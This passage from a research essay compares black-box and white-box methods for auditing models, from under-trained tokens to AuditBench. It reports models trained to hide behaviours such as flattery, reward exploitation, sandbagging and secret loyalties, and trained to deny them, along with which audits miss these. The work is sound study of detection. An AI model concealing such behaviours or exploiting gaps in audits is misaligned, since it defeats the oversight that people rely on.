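They also argue that auditors who use only black-box methods would probably miss failures triggered by unintelligible text, because nobody would think of the right text. That argument doesn't fit DALL-E 2 so well, since Daras and Dimakis found unintelligible prompts with queries alone. But they took those prompts from text the model had drawn in its own images, so their result doesn't show how anyone would find a string that never appears in a picture.

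### Tokens that the weights expose

Some oddities are easier to find in a model's weights than in its outputs. In language models, for example, some entries on the token list hardly ever occur in the training data, usually because developers built the list from one collection of text and trained the model on another. The model therefore learns little about how to handle these tokens. When researchers asked one OpenAI model to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", the best-known example, it answered "Distribute".

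Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find such tokens automatically:

1. Set aside tokens that typed text can never produce, and fragments of characters.
2. Rank the rest by their embeddings. In many models, training shrinks the embedding of a token that never occurs, or leaves it close to its small starting value, so a short embedding is a warning sign. For models that use the same table for input and output, the researchers instead looked for embeddings that point in the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused.
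3. Take the most suspicious 2% and test them with prompts that ask for repetition. Normal tokens become very likely in the model's output. If a token's probability stays below 1%, the test confirms it as under-trained.

Land and Bartolo checked the ranking on OLMo, a language model with public training data. They tested all 49,575 tokens with prompts, and 191 failed. Of those, 175 were among the 993 tokens ranked most suspicious. Choosing which tokens to test from the weights would therefore find 92% of the problem tokens with 2% of the tests.

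In most of the models, between 0.1% and 1% of the tokens were under-trained. GPT-J has the same token list as GPT-2 but was trained on different data. It had 200 confirmed under-trained tokens, compared with 49 and 67 for two sizes of GPT-2, so the list alone doesn't determine which tokens are under-trained.

These tokens are official vocabulary entries with no learned meaning, whereas "Apoploe vesrreaitais" seemed to have a meaning without being an entry. The tokens are also much easier to find, because a list of 50,000 is short enough to test one by one and each token has its own row of weights to inspect. A string of several tokens has no such row. Researchers have to run the string through the text encoder to get its embedding, so even with the weights they still have to decide which strings to try.

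Land and Bartolo also used both the model's weights and its outputs. They treated a short embedding only as a reason for suspicion, which they then confirmed or rejected by prompting the model.

### What queries can achieve

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access works for any kind of model and shows how the system behaves in practice. It suits the simplest form of the hidden vocabulary claim, which is about the pictures that strings produce. Using only prompts, Benjamin Hilton showed that the "bugs" string failed in another style, and Millière showed that his hybrid words worked.

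In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) show how much queries can reveal about a model under good conditions. They trained eight models on data from a stroke trial to predict whether patients would die or become dependent on care. They then made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the rest made predictions that jumped implausibly at some value of age, blood pressure or hours between the stroke and entry into the trial.

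GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could send made-up patients to a model and see the predictions, but nothing else. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models (96%), missing only the smallest reversal. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 flawed models, and the 95% confidence interval is wide, at 80% to 99%.

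Liu and Yang also asked for a formula that reproduces each model's predictions. On patients the auditor hadn't seen, the formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in those predictions, compared with 95.9% for a simpler formula that an analyst fitted. Giving the auditor the weights of two neural networks raised the figure for those two only from 94.7% to 95.1%.

The auditor also reported many problems that were minor or absent. The researchers could check 1,089 reports, and 60% of these failed a test set in advance. Most of the failures described real but small effects. About 15% of the checkable reports described something that the researchers couldn't find in the model. Even for the clean models, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem. Daras and Dimakis faced the same difficulty in showing that the patterns they noticed in their strings were real.

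An image generator is much harder to audit through its prompts than these models, which have only 25 inputs with known meanings. One planted flaw reversed the effect of being unconscious and changed the predictions for just 1% of patients. Random patients would rarely have revealed it, but the auditor could make up as many unconscious patients as it liked, and it found the flaw every time. Someone looking for nonwords that mean "bird" has no comparable list of properties to vary. The auditor also knew which three kinds of flaw to look for, and a script the researchers had written for those flaws found all 24.

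### Audits that compared levels of access

Auditing experiments on language models are closer to the DALL-E 2 problem, because these models also take free text as input. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then test whether people or programs can discover it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 exercise run by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model had learned to exploit flaws in how developers scored its answers. Some of the same researchers repeated the exercise with AI agents instead. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to the agents' success, more so than querying the model.

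*AuditBench* reached a different result on a much larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each copy of a language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for one country's interests. They used two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of teaching the model not to admit it, for a total of 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the behaviour in each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

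| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus the best black-box tool | 58.0% |
| Conversation plus summaries of an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Conversation plus a white-box tool that pushes activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a helper model to write many varied inputs for the model under investigation. The same techniques without the helper did no better than conversation alone, so the gain came mostly from trying a wider range of inputs. This fits the counting argument, since an auditor's main problem is finding the small fraction of prompts that are revealing in a huge space.

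White-box tools helped with some models. For models taught the behaviour through written descriptions and given the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models given the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with conversation alone.

The agent sometimes failed to use good clues from sparse autoencoders, one of the white-box tools. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoders showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a better investigator might have done more with the same evidence.

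Another reason for the poor results is that researchers have to run a model on some prompt to read its activations, and several of the white-box tools used the same 50 generic prompts. A behaviour that only appears in special cases may leave no trace in the activations for those prompts. One model in *AuditBench* gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour, but with a tool that generated varied user messages, the agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. White-box methods that depend on activations therefore share part of the sampling problem. Land and Bartolo avoided it because they could rank the tokens without running the model.

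Other experiments favour white-box access more clearly. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refused to reveal a secret about gender even though its activations contained strong signals of the answer. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), tests on activations often indicated substantial bias where tests on inputs and outputs showed little.

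*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Sheshadri et al., 2025) reports that black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. But the auditing game had only ten models and one team of auditors. Several white-box methods looked promising afterwards, when the researchers already knew which models were underperforming. That is much weaker evidence than success in the game itself, because it is easier to find a pattern when you know the answer, just as it is easier to find a meaning for a nonword after seeing its pictures.

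An auditor's prior suspicions seem to matter about as much as access. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that black-box auditors missed a planted loyalty unless they knew whom it favoured. The bird string was easy to test because Hilton already had both the string and its supposed meaning, and only had to type it in. Finding the rest of a vocabulary, if there was one, would have been much harder.

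These audits all used language models or small clinical models. A similar exercise could measure how well re-prompting works on image generators. One team would train a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to draw 20 nonwords in its images and respond to them in prompts. A second team, which didn't know the nonwords, would look for them, first with queries alone and then with access to the weights. If the second team found 15 of the 20 with queries alone, then finding none in an unmodified generator the same way would be good evidence that it had few or none. That evidence would be very weak if the team had found only one or two of the 20.
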